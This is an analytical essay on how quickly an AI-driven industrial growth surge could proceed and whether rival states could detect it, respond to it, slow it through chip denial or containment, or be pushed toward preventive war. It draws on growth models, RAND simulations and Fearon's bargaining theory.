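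A growth surge would be far too large to hide in this way, and its purpose would matter less than Biopreparat's did. It mattered to rivals whether Biopreparat was making vaccines or anthrax, but a country with ten times as many factories is more powerful even if they have made only consumer goods so far. A rival could therefore measure much of the shift in power without a defector to explain what the factories were for.

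The errors about pace apply more directly to an AI growth surge. The Air Staff expected Germany to expand its air force at the rate British officers would have chosen themselves. A finance ministry that has never seen an economy grow by 30% a year could make a similar mistake. It could have accurate counts of new factories and still expect growth to level off within a year, and many economists would share its doubts.

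The CIA struggled to value Soviet tanks in rubles because no outsider knew their price. A rival would also struggle to judge a country's economic strength from its robots and chips without knowing how much work each of them does. It could avoid some of this uncertainty by tracking physical quantities such as steel, megawatts and finished robots, much as counts of Soviet weapons held up better than estimates of their cost.

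The invention that starts a surge could still be secret, as the Shenzhen prototype was. ASML had a working EUV prototype in 2001 but the technology didn't produce commercial chips until 2019, and Aishengna plans to make only about 20 DUV machines in 2027. Advanced AI could shorten the time between a secret invention and mass production, which would give rivals less time to see new factories being built before production began.

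## Detection lag compared with economic doubling times

If a government needs eighteen months to respond, a rival whose output doubles once in a generation gains very little in that time, but one whose output doubles every year nearly triples it. The value of seeing a surge coming therefore depends on how fast the rival grows and how fast the government can respond. Researchers have studied the speed of growth far more closely than the speed of response.

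### How fast robots could multiply

Forethought's estimate that the stock of robots would at first double in about a year rests on two rough calculations by Davidson and Hadshar. In one, they suppose that American manufacturing made only more factories. In 2022 the sector added about $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment, so it would need about two years to duplicate them. They shorten this to a year or less because they expect AI managers to make the same equipment two to four times as productive.

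In the other method, Davidson and Hadshar calculate how soon a humanoid robot would earn back its cost. A robot that worked day and night, at twice the average worker's productivity, would do about $240,000 of work a year. At a price of $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. But that price assumes the maker can use existing factories, and a robot population that doubled every few months would need new ones built quickly. Allowing for this raises the estimate to between one and two years, and cheaper AI labour lowers it to about one. They trust this method less. Their appendix ends by putting the initial doubling time at "a few years", so one year is towards the fast end of what they consider likely.

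Growth would then speed up as manufacturers gained experience. If robots become twice as easy to make, their growth rate doubles. Based on costs in other industries, Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this would happen after the stock of robots had doubled between one and five times. If it takes three doublings, and each of the first three lasts a year, the next three take eighteen months in total and the three after that take nine months. The stock would then grow 512-fold in five years and three months. Davidson and Hadshar put the fastest possible doubling time at days or weeks.

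### Binder's input-output calculation

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, makes a much more detailed estimate in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). He uses input-output tables, in which the US government records what each of about 400 industries buys from the others. Companion tables list the buildings and machines each industry owns. Together, the tables show how much steel, electricity and machinery it takes to make more steel, electricity and machinery.

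*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, the start of Binder's technical series, sets out the method. For an economy in which everything grows at the same rate g, this has to hold for every good:

output = amount used up in production + amount that replaces worn-out equipment + g × amount contained in existing equipment

Binder looks for the mix of industries that allows the highest growth rate, g. John von Neumann showed how to find this mix in the 1930s. It contains far more machinery, metal and construction than today's American economy, and far fewer consumer goods.

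He assumes that AI and robots do all the work but that production methods otherwise stay as they were in 2017. A robot body costs $30,000, and one server with eight AI chips replaces more than a hundred workers. The server figure is very uncertain, because estimates of the computation needed to match a human brain span four orders of magnitude, but it has little effect on the result. If robots and computing both cost ten times as much and factories keep their present hours, the economy still doubles in just over two years.

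After allowing for poorer ores and construction delays, Binder gets a doubling time of 1.2 years if factories run as they would in a national emergency, and nine months if they never stop. Both figures assume the economy reinvests everything it makes. If people consume a plausible share of the output, the doubling times rise to about 2.2 and 1.2 years. Tables for other rich countries give similar results. Binder could not find reliable data for China, but expects somewhat faster growth there because Chinese production relies more on labour.

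These speeds are for an economy already reorganised for growth. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, Binder starts from the current American economy and keeps consumption at or above its present level. He uses energy production as a proxy for the size of the economy, because everything needs energy and adding power plants is slow. If the economy invests half its output and new capital takes six months to come into use, energy production doubles in 4.3 years, then doubles again in 2.3 years.

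Output of machinery and metals grows much sooner, doubling within months if there are no construction delays, because the United States makes far less of them than rapid growth requires. Binder also expects the prices of physical goods to rise at first, as investors outbid other buyers for machines and construction workers. A rival that watched machine-tool orders and prices could therefore notice the change years before national electricity use had doubled.

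Growth could also be faster than this. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, Binder assumes that producers can drop offices and driver's cabs, build cheaper machines that wear out sooner, and return to older methods that used more labour and less equipment. This lowers his central estimate of the doubling time to between four and eight months. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4*, he considers solar panels designed to last one year and finds that the energy supply could double in ten days to a month at best. That figure depends on panel technology that nobody yet makes at scale, and he thinks the supply of robots, vehicles and chips might well grow more slowly because their supply chains are long.

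### Objections to yearly doubling

Binder's work is good evidence that factories could physically multiply that fast, but much weaker evidence that they will. On the Effective Altruism Forum, the person who shared Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, commented that Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible "but say very little about its likelihood". Binder writes that economists who predict slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation will not happen, and that they may be right.

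Partial automation might produce much less growth. The economists Jones and Tonetti calculate that if businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950 but had kept getting better machines for the old ones, they would have lost 87% of their productivity growth up to 2023. The tasks that people still do become weak links, and better machines elsewhere cannot make up for them. Binder replies that if people had to do one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen could take it on, and production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of labour. This works only if those workers can do the remaining task, which is doubtful for work such as the final alignment of a chipmaking machine.

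Binder's readers raise chips more often than any other bottleneck. One argued that the most advanced chip plants are so complex and slow to build that they could hold back everything else, perhaps by the fourth doubling if not the first. Binder answered that chips are a small part of the equipment the economy would need, and that producers can compensate for long lead times by starting more plants. He conceded that he might be missing a bottleneck inside one of the broader industries in his tables. Such tables leave out details like ASML being the only maker of EUV machines.

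A doubling time of about a year is therefore reasonable for an economy that has automated everything and finished reorganising. Binder's figure of about four years is the better guide for the first few years, when a rival would be trying to work out what was happening.

### The parts of the response lag

The detection lag is the time a rival takes to collect evidence, analyse it and convince its leaders. The rival then has to decide how to respond and act. Nobody seems to have measured how long these steps would take for a growth surge, so the best available evidence comes from other cases.

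In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, less than two months passed between the arrival of the first Soviet medium-range missiles and the American naval blockade. The missiles reached Cuba by ship in early September. An American spy plane photographed them on 14 October, analysts identified them the next day, and President Kennedy saw the pictures on the 16th. He announced the blockade on 22 October, and it took effect two days later. Getting the photographs took more than a month, partly because of cloud and partly because officials were afraid of losing an aircraft, while identifying the missiles, choosing a response and starting the blockade took ten days. But the analysts already knew what a missile site looked like, and the navy was close by. A government facing its first growth surge would have no earlier surge to compare it with.

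Governments took much longer over the buildups described earlier, which provide three of the long cases in the table.

| Part of the lag | A short case | A long case | Assumed for a surge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | 5 weeks (missiles in Cuba) | 4 years (German work in the Soviet Union) | 3 months |
| Analysis | 1 day (missiles in Cuba) | At least 9 years (Soviet weapons prices) | 3 months |
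| Acceptance by leaders | 1 day (Kennedy) | Almost 4 years (Soviet bomb) | 6 months |
| Decision | 6 days (Kennedy) | About a year, if it needs a new budget | 3 months |
| Action | 2 days (blockade) | 2.5 to 6.5 years (building a chip plant) | 3 months |

The last column adds up to eighteen months, twelve of them for detection, and all of its figures are assumptions. Three months for collection allows for statistics that come out weeks late and for a second or third reading to confirm a trend. Leaders get the longest period because they would have to accept something that most economists have told them not to expect. Three months for action would be enough for sanctions or a cyberattack but far too short to build a competing industry.

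Governments can decide faster when they already have a suitable tool. According to Binder, the US government temporarily put export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its release. It was using existing powers over an American company, which is much easier than confronting a foreign state. Drawing on RAND's model of economic competition, Sytsma (2026) warns in *Decisive Economic Advantage* that the time for useful action may be shorter than normal policy cycles, and recommends that governments prepare their options in advance. He also advises them to track how quickly a leader is deploying AI and reinvesting the proceeds, instead of waiting for it to pass some milestone.

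### How much the leader grows in the meantime

If output doubles every T years, it doubles L/T times during a lag of L years. The leader's growth over the lag is therefore:

growth factor = 2^(L/T)

| Doubling time | Lag of 6 months | Lag of 18 months | Lag of 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 years (about 3% a year) | 1.02 | 1.05 | 1.13 |
| 7 years (about 10% a year) | 1.05 | 1.16 | 1.49 |
| 1 year | 1.41 | 2.8 | 16 |
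| 3 months | 4 | 64 | 65,536 |

At ordinary growth rates, the leading economy grows by only about an eighth during a four-year delay, like the Soviet delay in matching the American atomic bomb. At 10% a year, a lag of eighteen months is still tolerable. If the economy doubles every year, it becomes almost three times as large over the same lag. If it doubles every three months, it becomes 64 times as large, and noticing the growth at the start would be of little use to a rival. The largest numbers in the table are unrealistic because growth would reach physical limits first.

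Rearranging the formula gives the longest lag a government can tolerate. Suppose it thinks it could still bargain or compete if the leader had grown by half, but no more. It then has about 0.58 × T to respond, which is four years at a doubling time of seven years, seven months at one year, and about seven and a half weeks at three months. By this measure, the eighteen-month lag is too long for any doubling time under about two and a half years.

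Military planners might set a lower threshold than half. In Forethought's podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss why an economy twice the size of its rival's could have the equivalent of a 30-year technological lead. If so, a single doubling could be enough for military dominance. The comparison assumes that the extra output goes into better technology as readily as it did in the past. A leader that spent everything on steelworks and power plants might gain little technological advantage in the first year.

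Rivals have more time to respond in the early years than the row for yearly doubling suggests. If energy production takes 4.3 years to double, as in Binder's transition, it grows by no more than about 27% in eighteen months, and probably by less because growth is slowest at the start. A rival that recognised the surge in its first year or two would still face an economy of roughly the same size as before. A rival that waited for the growth to show clearly in national totals would be responding just as the doubling time shortened.

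### Subtracting the warning time

The lag begins with the first visible signature, but new plants produce nothing until builders finish them. A rival can therefore subtract the warning time, W, from its lag:

growth factor = 2^((L − W)/T)

If W is longer than L, the response arrives before the new capacity does. Sytsma cites industry timelines of 1.25 to 5.5 years for data centres and 2.5 to 6.5 years for chip plants. If a chip plant took 2.5 years, a rival with an eighteen-month lag could act a year before it opened. If a data centre took 1.25 years, the same rival would act three months after it opened. By then, a leader doubling yearly would have grown by about 19%, compared with 180% over the full eighteen months.

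These timelines somewhat overstate how much warning rivals would get. Sytsma uses them to estimate how quickly a follower could catch up in hardware, and they probably include planning and permits, which satellites cannot see. Huawei's site in Horinger went from land clearing to spinning fans in about twenty months. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, which Binder treats as about the fastest that large industrial projects are now built.

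Some growth would come with almost no warning. Factories that switch from one shift to three need more power and materials but no new buildings. Binder finds that running plants much harder shortens the first doubling of energy production from 4.3 years to 2.4, excluding construction delays from both figures. The stage of AI-directed human labour would also give little warning, so rivals would have to rely on electricity and freight data, and advance warning would offset very little of their detection lag.

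### When AI shortens construction too

The AI that ran the factories would also help build them. Robot crews could work at night, and planners could order parts and arrange deliveries more efficiently. Binder thinks this could cut the construction time for a large plant to between three and six months. Some delay would remain because concrete still has to harden and a chip plant needs time to get its process working.

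Shorter construction hurts a rival twice, because it reduces the warning and speeds up the growth. Binder uses a simple model to show how build times limit growth. Suppose that each unit of capital produces a units of new capital a year, and that new capital comes into use after a delay of d years. The growth rate g then satisfies:

g = a × e^(−g × d)

When d is short compared with the doubling time, g is close to a. When d is long, better machines help much less, because growth is limited mainly by how long buildings take to construct. The table applies the model to three cases, taking the delay as the warning time and assuming the same eighteen-month lag.

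| New capital per unit each year (a) | Build time and warning | Doubling time | Leader's growth before the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 months | 12 months | 2.0 times |
| 4 | 6 months | 4.9 months | 5.5 times |
| 4 | 5 weeks | 2.8 months | 64 times |

Faster construction in the third case cuts the warning time to a fifth of what it was in the second, but the doubling time only to a little over half. A rival with the same lag in both cases therefore faces a leader that is 64 times its original size in the third case, compared with 5.5 times in the second, although the machines are no more productive.

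The model also rules out very fast doubling when construction is slow. For an economy to double every three months with build times of fifteen months, each factory would have to produce nearly ninety times its own value in new capital every year. American manufacturing produces about half its own value. An economy that takes more than a year to build a plant will not double every few months, so construction times are worth tracking separately from growth. If a country began building large plants in three months instead of eighteen, its rivals would know that their warning time was disappearing, regardless of the growth figures.

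### Why faster-than-exponential growth is worse for a latecomer

A follower that is one year behind on an exponential path always trails by the same factor, but on a hyperbolic path the factor keeps rising. A simple case is:

Y = Y0 ÷ (1 − k × Y0 × t)

Y is output after t years, Y0 is output at the start, and k sets the speed. In this case the growth rate doubles whenever output doubles, which corresponds to the fast end of Davidson and Hadshar's range. With Y0 = 1 and k = 0.1, the figures are:

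| Year | Leader | Follower one year behind | Ratio | Leader's next doubling takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 2.5 years |
| 8 | 5 | 3.3 | 1.5 | 1 year |
| 9 | 10 | 5 | 2 | 6 months |
| 9.9 | 100 | 9.1 | 11 | 18 days |

Between years 5 and 9.9, the follower falls from five sixths of the leader's size to one eleventh, even though it copies the leader's path exactly, one year late, and its own growth keeps accelerating. The ratio of the leader's size to the follower's is 1 + 1/(10 − t), where t is the time in years, so the same one-year delay leaves the follower proportionally further behind as year 10 approaches.

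Forecasting from past growth makes this worse. In year 8, a rival's analysts would find that the leader's last doubling had taken two years. If they projected that rate over an eighteen-month lag, they would expect the leader to grow by a factor of 1.7 before their government could act, but it would grow fourfold, from 5 to 20. To avoid this error, analysts would have to compare successive doubling times. Doing so with any confidence would take several doublings, and by then the leader would be several times larger.

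### Where the formulas break down

The hyperbolic formula gives infinite output in year 10, which is impossible, and the exponential formula also fails if it runs for long enough. In both cases something has to become scarce. *On the thermodynamic limits to AI-powered economic growth* (2025), a blog essay, argues that people would use more AI as it became more efficient, so energy use would rise and thermodynamic limits would prevent explosive growth altogether.

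Binder's figures suggest that resource limits would come too late to help a rival. The world now uses about 18 terawatts of power, and solar panels of his design covering all land could supply about 6,000, which leaves room for about eight doublings. Other resources would run short sooner. Oil would be largely exhausted by the time the economy had grown fourfold, and his panels would use up the known reserves of iodine and caesium after two or three doublings of world power, though substitutes probably exist. Nobody would cover all the land with panels, but three doublings would make the economy eight times as large, and a leader could get that far before most of these limits applied.

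Bottlenecks within the economy could matter much earlier and might help or harm a rival. If chips or power equipment held growth back, the leader's doubling time would stay long and a delayed response would do the rival less harm. But AI might still keep improving. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* rejects explosive economic growth but predicts an intelligence explosion that greatly speeds up science and technology. In that case, the balance of power could shift without a matching rise in steel, electricity or construction, and a rival that relied on doubling times would underestimate the threat.

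Rivals could also use AI to shorten their lag. AI can already search satellite images and compare trade records far faster than people can. If it cut collection and analysis from six months to one, the eighteen-month lag would fall to thirteen, and with yearly doubling the leading economy would grow by a factor of 2.1 during the lag instead of 2.8. With doubling every three months, the factor would still be about 20. Most of the remaining delay would be the time political leaders needed to believe the analysis, agree on a response and carry it out. AI advice might speed this up, but a cautious government would want to check an AI system's claim that a rival was about to outgrow it, especially if that rival had better AI and a reason to mislead it.

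## What a late response can still achieve

Apart from negotiating, a government that recognises a rival's surge late can respond peacefully in two ways. It can try to catch up by copying the leader's technology and building its own factories, or try to slow the leader by cutting off supplies and markets. Both get harder as the gap widens. How much harder depends on how easily technology spreads and on what drives the leader's growth.

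### How a bloc could outgrow the rest

In his Forethought essay, Tom Davidson suggests that the United States could come to produce more than half of world output, the share it would need to outgrow everyone else. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Davidson estimates that a similar rise would take the American share from a quarter to about 70%. (A quarter cannot rise eightfold, so he presumably means the ratio of American output to everyone else's, which would go from 1:3 to 8:3.) The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output, so they could also trade with each other and shut out the rest. A follower can also join a larger trading bloc to make up for some of what it lacks in size.

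Breaking off trade would hurt the leader too, because no country makes everything it needs. Davidson imagines a sudden break that cuts every country's output to a third. A leader with more than half of world output would still have more than half, and if its output then doubled every year, it would recover its original output in about nineteen months. This assumes equal losses, but a leader cut off from ASML's chipmaking machines might lose more than the countries that kept them. Davidson expects a gradual separation to be more likely, in which the leader's output grows more slowly for a while but never falls.

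Members of a leading bloc might also worry that some of them will be outgrown in turn. If 51 people out of 100 can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later outgrow the remaining 25. Davidson does not find this argument very convincing, because a common ideology could hold a bloc together and a national government could stop part of its own economy from breaking away. Still, a follower could presumably exploit the worry by offering the bloc's junior members a better deal.

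The objection he takes most seriously is that rivals can copy the leader. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades by adopting technology others had already developed. OpenAI made it easier for others to build systems like its o1 model just by announcing it with a graph showing that the model did better when it used more computing power to answer.

Ordinary trade would also spread the technology. AI that can do mental but not physical work is most valuable when combined with workers, machines and raw materials, most of which are outside the United States. Davidson therefore expects American AI companies to compete to sell their systems to manufacturers in countries such as Germany. The AI would direct German workers in building robots, and those robots would build the next generation in Germany. The US government could ban such sales, but American companies might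 then lose customers to Chinese competitors.

Davidson tentatively concludes that a leader could outgrow the world only if its government made a large, well-coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. He does not know whether any government would make such an effort.

### Whether copying can keep pace

An older argument is less hopeful for followers. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, supposes that AI will make progress 10 to 100 times faster than during the Industrial Revolution. He sees no reason for leaks and spying to speed up as much, since they would still depend on people working in companies and governments. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still tested its first bomb four years after the United States. If progress were ten times faster, a four-year lag would amount to forty years of progress at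 the old pace.

Kokotajlo believes that, at several points in the past 300 years, a country 30 years ahead of everyone else could have conquered the world. A three-year lead would be enough if progress ran ten times faster, and a little under four months if it ran a hundred times faster.

The leader could get that far ahead even if it invented less than its rivals combined. In Kokotajlo's simple model, every project can use all public inventions plus its own secret ones. Suppose ten rivals each publish five inventions a year while the leader makes ten and keeps them secret. After a year the leader has 60 inventions to work with and each rival has 50, although the rivals made five times as many between them. The leader does need enough money to manage without selling its best technology. Kokotajlo gave a 30% or higher chance that a single AI project could gain a decisive strategic advantage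 in such a world, and described his case as an argument by analogy.

The analogy is weaker for factories than for AI laboratories. Kokotajlo notes that Britain passed laws to keep its early industrial technology at home, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out the plans and expertise anyway. He argues that this happened because whole economies leak far more than AI projects do. A growth surge would also involve a whole economy, with thousands of suppliers and customers. But Britain had to keep its secrets for decades, while a leader whose output doubled every year might need to keep its own for only two or three years.

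How much a late follower can achieve depends largely on its AI. Engineers with little AI help might spend a year taking apart an imported robot and learning to make it, by which time the leader would be selling something better. With AI nearly as good as the leader's, they could work far faster, and they would have a finished product to start from. During an intelligence explosion, though, six-month-old AI might be much worse than the newest. The follower's prospects would improve if AI progress then levelled off while factories still had years of growth ahead, because the follower could get comparable AI in time to use it. If the intelligence and industrial explosions overlapped, it might not get comparable AI in time.

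### How closely followers trail in AI

The best available measure of followers' lag comes from open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Some of the strongest come from Chinese companies. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, on an index that combines many tests. The gap was 8 points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, Epoch AI had put the lag at three months, or about 7 points.

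The lag is longer for some skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities, where the best open-weight model is GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. The lag was about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

A lag in months can make a follower look closer than it is, because it measures how long ago the leader reached the follower's present level and leaves out the leader's progress since then. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives an example from June. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on one index, matching GPT-5.4, which had come out 3.4 months earlier, but by then the best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 60.

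The followers' models are nevertheless good enough for paid work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek-R1, an earlier Chinese model. They judge that two newer open-weight models, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the coding and other tasks that account for Anthropic's rapid revenue growth.

If a four-month lag persisted while progress ran ten times faster, it would equal a little over three years at the old pace. At a hundred times, it would equal 33 years, which is enough for world conquest by Kokotajlo's reckoning. The recent figures cannot show whether the lag would persist, because AI progress did not speed up anything like tenfold over the period they cover. They also cover only released models. If a leader kept its best AI for its own laboratories and factories, followers could not download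 it, test it or learn from it, and the true lag could grow without outsiders noticing.

### Why a model gap is not an industrial gap

A follower can download a model in hours, but it needs chips, power plants and robots to use it across an economy. Sytsma makes this point about DeepSeek-R1. More efficient training can close a gap in AI capability without closing the gap in how widely each country uses AI, and it does nothing to close a gap in infrastructure.

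If output doubles every year, a follower that copies the leader's growth four months late is about a fifth smaller than the leader. A follower that starts two and a half years late, because it has to wait for its first advanced chip plant, is less than a fifth of the leader's size.

The industrial gap may also favour the country that is behind in AI. Sytsma thinks China's record of building and deploying on a large scale could give it an advantage even without the best models. China could then lead a growth surge with AI a few months behind the best. American officials who watched only model scores might not realise that the United States had fallen behind in the surge.

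### RAND's model of a widening lead

Sytsma's model for RAND treats these gaps separately. It has a leader and a follower, and it tracks the gap in the quality of their AI and other technology (x), the gap in how widely they use AI (z) and the gap in hardware (h). It also tracks a gap in other capital when investment is slow to adjust. The gaps are logarithms, so a gap of 0 means that the two sides are equal and an income gap of 4.6 means that the leader's income is a hundred times the follower's. After the leader's initial head start has faded, the gaps change as follows:

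dx/dt = λx × x + β × (the smaller of z and h)

dz/dt = λz × z + ρ × x − τ × (any excess of z over h)

dh/dt = λh × h + μ × y

The λ terms describe how each gap would change by itself. A negative value means that the gap shrinks as the follower copies and catches up. With λx at −0.14, the technology gap would halve in about five years. β measures how much the leader learns from using AI widely, and ρ measures how strongly better technology leads to wider use. μ measures how much an income gap, y, turns into a hardware gap, and τ measures how strongly a shortage of hardware holds back the use of AI.

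Three kinds of feedback can make a small lead grow:

| Feedback | Condition | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion | λx > 0 | Better AI speeds up the development of AI |
| Development flywheel | β × ρ > λx × λz | Wide use improves AI, which leads to wider use |
| Hardware moat | β × μ > λx × (λh + μ) | Income pays for hardware, which allows more use and more learning |

The flywheel condition applies when hardware is plentiful, and the hardware condition applies when hardware is scarce and investment adjusts quickly. Neither condition requires an intelligence explosion. If the technology and deployment gaps would each shrink at a rate of 0.2 a year, λx × λz is 0.04, so β and ρ need only be slightly above 0.2 each for the flywheel to start. In practice, a leader that expands its use of AI soon runs short of hardware, so the flywheel seldom works alone for long.

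Nobody knows the true values of these parameters, so Sytsma ran 4,000 Monte Carlo simulations, each using values drawn at random from wide ranges. Each simulation covered 20 years, with a head start of 3 to 24 months. The gap closes in about 21% of the runs. In another 28% it is growing, but so slowly that the leader's income after 20 years averages only 1.3 times the follower's. In the remaining 51%, or 2,024 runs, the leader's income reaches a hundred times the follower's. The share of runs with this hundredfold lead ranges from 39% with a three-month head start and slow investment to 62% with a two-year head start and fast investment.

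An intelligence explosion occurred in 96% of the cases that reached a hundredfold gap. The hardware moat accounted for 80 of the remaining cases and the flywheel for only two. According to Sytsma's summary, the median time to a hundredfold gap was about 14.5 years without an explosion and about 10 years with one, though some of the runs with an explosion took only three.

The ranges largely determine these proportions. Sytsma drew λx uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about five runs in eight had an intelligence explosion from the start. Of the roughly 1,500 runs that did not, only 82, about one in eighteen, reached a hundredfold gap. At least in this model, then, an industrial surge without an intelligence explosion would be much less likely to leave a follower hopelessly behind.

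The upper limit of 0.50 comes from a rough calculation:

0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 ≈ 0.53

The 1.4 is the recent yearly logarithmic growth rate of AI software efficiency, and the 4 is how many times faster Sytsma assumes software would improve if AI did the research. He also assumes that half of software progress matters for technology in general (0.5) and that a quarter of the extra speed remains a lasting advantage for the leader (0.25). If only an eighth remained, the limit would be half as high. He had no historical evidence for β and ρ, so he let them vary from 0 to 1.

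### Intervening when the leader is five times richer

To test late responses, Sytsma took the runs that ended in a hundredfold gap and restarted them from the moment the leader's income reached five times the follower's. He then applied one of two packages of measures until year 20.

"Full-stack denial" restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and to the supplies it needs to expand its hardware. The medium version lowers learning from use (β) and reinvestment in hardware (μ) by 20%, tightens the hardware bottleneck (τ) by 40%, and lowers λx by 0.04 and λh by 0.02. "Ecosystem containment" is meant to keep the leader's AI out of allied and other foreign markets through technical standards, procurement rules and limits on platform access. The medium version lowers β by 10%, ρ by 20% and λz by 0.02. For both policies, the changes are half as large in the weak version and 1.5 times as large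 in the strong one.

| Package | Strength | Hundredfold gap averted, with an intelligence explosion | Hundredfold gap averted, without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| | Medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| | Strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| | Medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| | Strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

When strong denial failed to prevent the hundredfold gap, it delayed the gap by an average of 1.3 years with an explosion and 6.9 years without one. Strong containment delayed it by about a month with an explosion and 1.3 years without one.

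Denial does badly against an intelligence explosion mainly because it leaves the source of the explosion intact. Even the strong version lowers λx by only 0.06. If λx was 0.25, the technology gap (in logarithms) would by itself have doubled about every 2.8 years, and after denial it would still double about every 3.6 years. The measures could turn λx negative only if it was barely above zero. Sytsma did not test larger cuts, so the low figure of 11.5% applies only to a moderate slowdown. A follower that could halve the leader's pace of AI research might do better.

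The success rates also look better than they should in one respect, because a run counts as a success even if the leader ends up 90 times richer. Strong denial kept the final gap below fiftyfold in only 8.0% of cases with an explosion, compared with 85.5% of cases without one. However, the 85.5% and the 92.8% come from only about 80 runs.

### Acting before the gap is fivefold

A response that starts at a fivefold gap starts late. If the two economies began at the same size and the follower did not grow, a leader whose output doubled every year would be five times as large after about two years and four months. A government with the eighteen-month response lag assumed earlier would act ten months before that, when the leader was 2.8 times as large.

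Sytsma also varied how large the gap is when the measures begin. In runs with an intelligence explosion, strong denial averts a hundredfold gap about a quarter of the time if the follower applies it early, but the success rate falls quickly as the starting gap grows. Without an explosion, strong denial works about equally well at any of the earlier starting points, while the medium and weak versions become less effective the later they begin.

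Sytsma concludes in his summary that weaker measures taken early work better than stronger ones taken late. His detailed results support early action but show that strength also matters a great deal. Without an explosion, strong denial at a fivefold gap succeeds three times as often as weak denial. With an explosion, even early, strong denial fails in about three cases out of four.

A follower would therefore need to know what was driving the leader's growth. The hardware moat is the easiest feedback to observe, because it requires construction, and denial can disrupt it most effectively. An intelligence explosion on existing servers would be harder to see and to stop. The speed of growth is a clue, since the hundredfold gaps arrive sooner in an explosion, but a follower that waited to measure it would lose the chance to act early.

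### Who has the leverage to slow a leader

The model leaves out much of what would decide whether denial worked. It has no war, alliances or third countries, and no trade in goods between the two sides. The follower's measures do it no harm, the leader does not retaliate or find other suppliers, and operators never lose control of their AI. The follower also catches up at the same rate however far behind it is. Sytsma notes that if a larger gap made followers catch up faster, fewer runs would diverge, and the gap in those that did would eventually stop growing, though it might still be very large.

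More importantly, a follower may be unable to impose the measures at all. The best-known controls on AI chips are American restrictions on sales to China, which the country with the better AI is using against the one behind. To do the same to the United States, a follower would have to control something that American companies could not get elsewhere. The Netherlands has ASML and Taiwan makes most of the world's most advanced chips, but both are close American partners. China refines most of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in motors and electronics, and it restricted exports of several of them in 2025. A leader with very capable AI would probably find substitutes faster than countries have in the past, and it could stockpile supplies before the restrictions began.

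Containment depends even more on other countries. A follower with a fifth of the leader's income would have to persuade them to give up the cheapest robots and the best AI on the market, and it would have less to offer in return than the leader. A large group of followers might succeed, especially if they acted together while they still produced most of the world's output. But at that stage the surge would look most like an ordinary investment boom, and each government would have to accept a definite loss of trade to prevent a danger that many economists doubted. A follower that controlled no essential supply and could not assemble such a group would have few ways to slow the leader apart from sabotage or war.

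## When an expected shift in power leads to preventive war

Early in a surge, a follower that cannot slow the leader peacefully may still have armed forces about as strong as the leader's. Political scientists have worked out when a state in that position would do better to attack than to wait. This depends mainly on how far and how fast power shifts and how damaging a war would be, and surprisingly little on the leader's intentions.

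### Why states usually have something better than war

Suppose two states dispute a prize worth 10. One of them would win a war over it 70% of the time, and each side would lose 1 by fighting. On average, the stronger state could expect 6 from the war and the weaker one 2, so a peaceful split would leave another 2 to share. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked why states fight when such bargains exist, and gave two main answers. States may disagree about who would win, because each has military secrets and reasons to bluff. Or the state that is getting stronger may be unable to promise credibly to keep the bargain later, which is called the commitment problem.

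Satellite images and trade records can reduce disagreement about strength, but they do not reduce the commitment problem, which arises even when both governments agree exactly on how strong each side is and will be. The follower has a reason to attack because both governments accurately expect the gap to widen.

### Fearon's condition step by step

In each period of Fearon's model, a leader and a follower divide a prize worth 1, such as territory, influence or terms of trade. Both sides value a benefit next period at δ (the discount factor) times the same benefit now. If δ = 0.9, holding the whole prize forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which equals 1 ÷ (1 − δ), or 10. The leader would win a war with probability p1 now and p2 from the next period onwards. The winner keeps the whole prize forever, and fighting reduces the follower's payoff by c, measured in units of one period's prize.

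Start with what happens after the shift. Fighting then would be worth this much to the follower:

(1 − p2) ÷ (1 − δ) − c

The leader knows this and demands as much as it can without making the follower fight. Its share of each period's prize is:

x2 = p2 + c × (1 − δ)

The leader would like to promise now that it will ask for less, but nobody could hold it to that. The most it can do is to hand over the entire prize for the one period before the shift. Waiting is therefore worth at most:

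1 + δ × (1 − x2) ÷ (1 − δ)

Fighting now is worth:

(1 − p1) ÷ (1 − δ) − c

The follower attacks if fighting now is worth more than waiting. Putting in x2 and simplifying gives the condition for war:

δ × p2 − p1 > c × (1 − δ)²

Suppose that δ is 0.9 and the leader's chance of winning rises from 0.5 to 0.8. The formula then overstates the follower's willingness to attack. Its left side is 0.22 and its right side is 0.01 × c, so the follower would attack whenever war costs it less than 22, even though the whole prize is worth only 10. The error arises because the formula assumes that the follower still has something to lose after the shift. Once c passes 2, x2 would be more than 1, but the leader cannot take more than everything. Beyond that point, waiting is worth 1 to the follower and fighting is worth 5 − c, so it does better to attack only if c is below 4, which is still 40% of the prize.

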